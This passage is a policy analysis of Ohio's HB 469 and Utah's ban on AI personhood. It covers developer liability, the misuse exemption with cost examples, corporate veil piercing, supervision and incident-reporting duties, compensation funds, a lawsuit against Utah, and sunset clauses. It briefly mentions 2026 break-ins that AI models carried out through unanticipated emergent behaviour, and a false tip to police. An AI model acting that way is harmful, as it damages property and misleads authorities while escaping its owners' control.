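People harmed by their own use of a chatbot could fare worse under the bill. If someone follows dangerous advice from ChatGPT, that person is both the victim and the user, so OpenAI could argue that the bill makes them responsible for the harm. The victim, or the family if the victim died, would still have to prove a defect or negligence, and would also have to rebut that argument.

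### The exemption for misuse

Claggett has promised developers that they will not be blamed when somebody misuses software that works correctly. Section 1357.06(B) accordingly shields them from liability for "mere misuse or intentional wrongdoing" by a user or owner, unless the victim proves negligence or a design defect.

Suppose the clause removed 40% of the claims that would otherwise succeed against the developer in the worked example. The developer's chance of paying would fall from 60% to 36%, and its expected payment from $600m to $360m. Low care would then cost it $14.4m, medium care $17.2m and high care $21.6m, so it would switch from medium care to low. Removing just over one in six of those claims would be enough to cause the switch, because the developer chooses low care once its expected payment falls below $500m.

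| Effect of the bill on the developer | Chance of paying | Expected payment | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misuse clause repeats existing law | 60% | $600m | Medium care |
| The misuse clause removes 40% of successful claims | 36% | $360m | Low care |
| The developer is responsible as an owner for any harm | 90% | $900m | High care |

The first row is probably closest to the truth. Even without the bill, a victim who sues a developer over a stranger's crime usually has to prove negligence or a defect, and the bill preserves both kinds of claim. American courts generally expect manufacturers to protect against foreseeable misuse. If a developer knew that criminals were using its model to attack hospitals and did nothing, a victim could still argue that the developer was negligent.

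The clause might still block a few claims. Its first sentence lets victims sue over defective instructions or construction, but in cases of misuse the second sentence mentions only negligence and design defects. In those cases, a victim who blamed a missing warning might have to prove negligence. The clause could also prevent courts from developing a rule that makes developers strictly liable for crimes committed with very dangerous models. No such rule exists now, so blocking it would not reduce the developer's current expected payments, but it would remove one way those payments could increase.

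Witnesses disagreed about existing law. TechNet, an industry group whose members include several leading AI companies, told legislators that product liability already covers negligent or defective design. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, thought product liability generally does not cover software, because software is not tangible property. If Scott is right and the bill brings software within product liability, victims would gain a claim they do not have today, which could outweigh anything they lost through the misuse clause. But the bill allows liability only when it is "consistent with principles of product liability", and a court could decide that those principles still exclude software.

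Scott recognized that covering software would significantly burden any software company. He thought it might be prohibitive for open-source developers, who publish their code for others to use, and recommended exempting them. An exemption for small hobby projects would do little harm, but one that covered the most capable models would remove the developer's liability in cases where nobody can recall the model after an accident.

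None of this would protect a developer in accidents like the 2026 break-ins, because nobody misused the models. The bill defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviours that a system's creators did not program but, as Strohacker points out, never uses the term again. Claggett may have intended a rule about who pays for harm caused by these behaviours. Without such a rule, or a ban like California's on the autonomy defence, a developer could still argue that it could not have foreseen what its model did.

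### Parent companies and underfunded subsidiaries

Ohio courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. In *Dombroski v. WellPoint* (2008), the state's Supreme Court required proof that the parent had used its control to commit fraud, an illegal act or something similarly unlawful. Section 1357.11 lists three situations in which a victim of an AI accident could try to pierce the veil:

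- Somebody deliberately gave an AI subsidiary too little money, in order to evade paying damages.
- A company used its corporate structure to hide or deflect liability.
- The parent directly controlled decisions about the AI system while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

Under the bill, a parent is liable only if the victim proves at least one item on this list, but proving one may not be enough. A court could also require the victim to pass the ordinary Ohio test, which would make the list less generous to victims than it looks.

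Suppose the developer puts its system in a subsidiary that has $20m, and the developer can lose more than that only if a court pierces the corporate veil. It would take medium care only if victims had about a 49% chance of piercing the veil, and high care only if they had about an 80% chance. Those odds would be hard to reach, because victims would have to prove why the company funded its subsidiary as it did. A rule requiring every AI subsidiary to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance would not require proof of intent.

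The third situation also gives parent companies a reason to stay out of safety decisions, as the *Bestfoods* ruling did in pollution cases. Ohio could weaken that incentive by protecting parents that intervene only to make a system safer.

Another sentence in the section may override these limits. It prevents companies from using exemptions under Ohio's corporate law, whose protections include limited liability, to evade responsibility for direct harm, "particularly in cases of reckless, negligent, or deceptive conduct". A court that applied this sentence literally could make owners pay for any direct harm their company's AI system caused, which would leave the list of three situations with little purpose.

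### Supervision, labels and incident reports

The bill's duty to supervise would support oversight, since an owner cannot supervise a system that it has no power to correct or stop. An owner that placed an AI system in a company with no members and gave up the passwords would find it hard to comply. The duty applies only to owners, but the bill defines owners so broadly that the term probably includes developers, at least while they run the system.

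Section 1357.09, which tells companies to prioritize safety, is vaguer. Evaluations "may be required", but the bill does not specify who could require them. Scott found the section too abstract and suggested that companies disclose how they modelled the risks during development. Victims could use such disclosures to show that a developer knew about a danger, and insurers could use them to set premiums.

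The clause about labels is useful because it would stop a developer from escaping liability merely by advertising its model as "aligned", meaning that the model's goals match what people want. The developer could still present the tests behind the label, which are better evidence. The same section makes owners responsible for "demonstrating adequate safety features". If a court read this as requiring the owner to prove it was careful, victims would no longer lose cases for lack of evidence held on the developer's computers.

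Section 1357.12 requires owners or developers to promptly notify the "relevant authorities" of incidents that involve death, significant bodily harm or major property damage. But a quiet break-in that copied a database might not count as major property damage, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police would not. These are the incidents outsiders are least likely to notice. The bill does not identify the relevant authorities and sets no penalty for failing to report.

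In the official estimate, *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, Meeker (2025) found no direct fiscal effect on the state, which the lack of an enforcer helps explain. Meeker also thought the bill might make some lawsuits easier to decide, while TechNet predicted more uncertainty and litigation. TechNet is probably right about the first few years, because many of the liability clauses have two plausible meanings, although a handful of appellate rulings could settle most of the questions.

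The definition of AI needs narrowing too. Scott noted that it covers spellcheckers and satellite navigation, and Claggett agreed to work on it. A definition that broad applies the duties to thousands of harmless products, which makes it harder to set a demanding standard for the few systems that could cause a disaster.

### Would a ban block compensation funds?

Some proposals for AI defendants depend on a fund that belongs to the AI system. Utah's ban and Ohio's bill would both prevent an AI system from owning one. They need not prevent a trustee or an insurer from holding the same money for victims, because those entitled to it would be human beings or companies. The developer would have the same incentives whether the AI system owned the fund or a trustee or insurer held it.

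A trust for the AI system's own benefit is more doubtful, as an argument about pet trusts in Utah shows. Utah lets people leave money in trust for an animal's care. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed in a lawsuit against Utah's ban, argues that this gives the animal a right to the money, which makes it a legal person for that limited purpose. If so, the ban would make pet trusts unenforceable. The state's lawyers did not concede this and replied that someone with an actual pet trust would be better placed to raise it.

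If a court accepted the argument, a developer in Utah could not create an enforceable trust with its model as the beneficiary. The developer could still promise a donation to a charity, which would hold the right to the money.

Ohio's property clause creates a different risk. A fund for the victims of a particular AI system is arguably an asset "associated with" that system, so the bill might attribute it to the developer. If the developer went bankrupt, its lenders could then claim money meant for the victims. A court might well reject this reading, but a sentence exempting compensation funds would remove the doubt.

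### The challenge to Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, filed its suit in Salt Lake City in January 2025 with a local lawyer, Joel Ban. It argues that the legislature has taken over the courts' work. Judges have long developed the common law, the rules made by their own decisions, and have sometimes recognized new rights. Utah's ban stops them from considering whether anything on the list deserves rights.

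The complaint also calls the law vague. Utah's list does not include companies, but Brooks had told a reporter that the bill's intent was "to define personhood as a human being". The group argues that this puts companies' legal status in doubt. The doubt seems slight, since the statute's definition of personhood refers to the rights of "a person other than an individual".

Utah asked the court to dismiss the case in March 2025. It argued that the group lacked standing because it had suffered no injury of its own, and that a new state law would soon abolish the public-importance exception the group relied on. On the main question, Utah's lawyers cited a state Supreme Court decision that lets the legislature override common-law rulings. They also argued that the ban does not bind future legislatures, which can amend or repeal it.

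The Nonhuman Rights Project wants Utah judges to be free to consider whether animals have rights, but it is not asking the court to decide that question, Davis explains in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*. In its reply, the group accepts that Utah's courts might never recognize a nonhuman person even without the ban (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025). The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

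If the group won, developers in Utah would have little reason to change their behaviour. Courts would regain the power to recognize an AI system as a person, but somebody would still have to persuade them to use it. Utah has the stronger argument about legislative power, at least for rules that come only from the common law, and its argument about standing could end the case before a judge reaches that question.

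### Expiry dates

Rost objects that these laws treat an unsettled scientific question as closed. He cites a survey in which the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws or bills he examined provides for a scientific review or has a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless the legislature renewed it.

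He suggests that Oklahoma's ban could last for ten years at a time. Alternatively, if the evidence about AI minds had changed, a report from a body such as the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, could make a review compulsory. Britain has a standing committee that advises on animal sentience in a similar way.

Rost also worries that officials may stop asking questions that a legislature appears to have answered. After Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control in 1996, the agency's spending on gun violence research fell by 96%, although the law did not forbid such research. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because the AI bills do not restrict funding.

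His claim that the bans close the question permanently is too strong, since any legislature can repeal its own ban, as Utah's lawyers told the court. But legislators would have to find the time and the votes for a repeal, whereas a sunset clause would make them decide whether to renew the ban. A sunset clause would also reduce safety little, because AI systems would not automatically gain rights if a ban on personhood expired.

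An expiry date for all of HB 469 would be riskier, because the duties to supervise AI systems and report accidents would lapse too. Developers might also delay expensive precautions if they expected their liability to fall in the tenth year. Ohio could avoid both problems by setting an expiry date only for the declaration that AI systems are not sentient. The liability rules do not depend on that declaration, since a developer can be liable for the harm its system causes whether or not the system is sentient.
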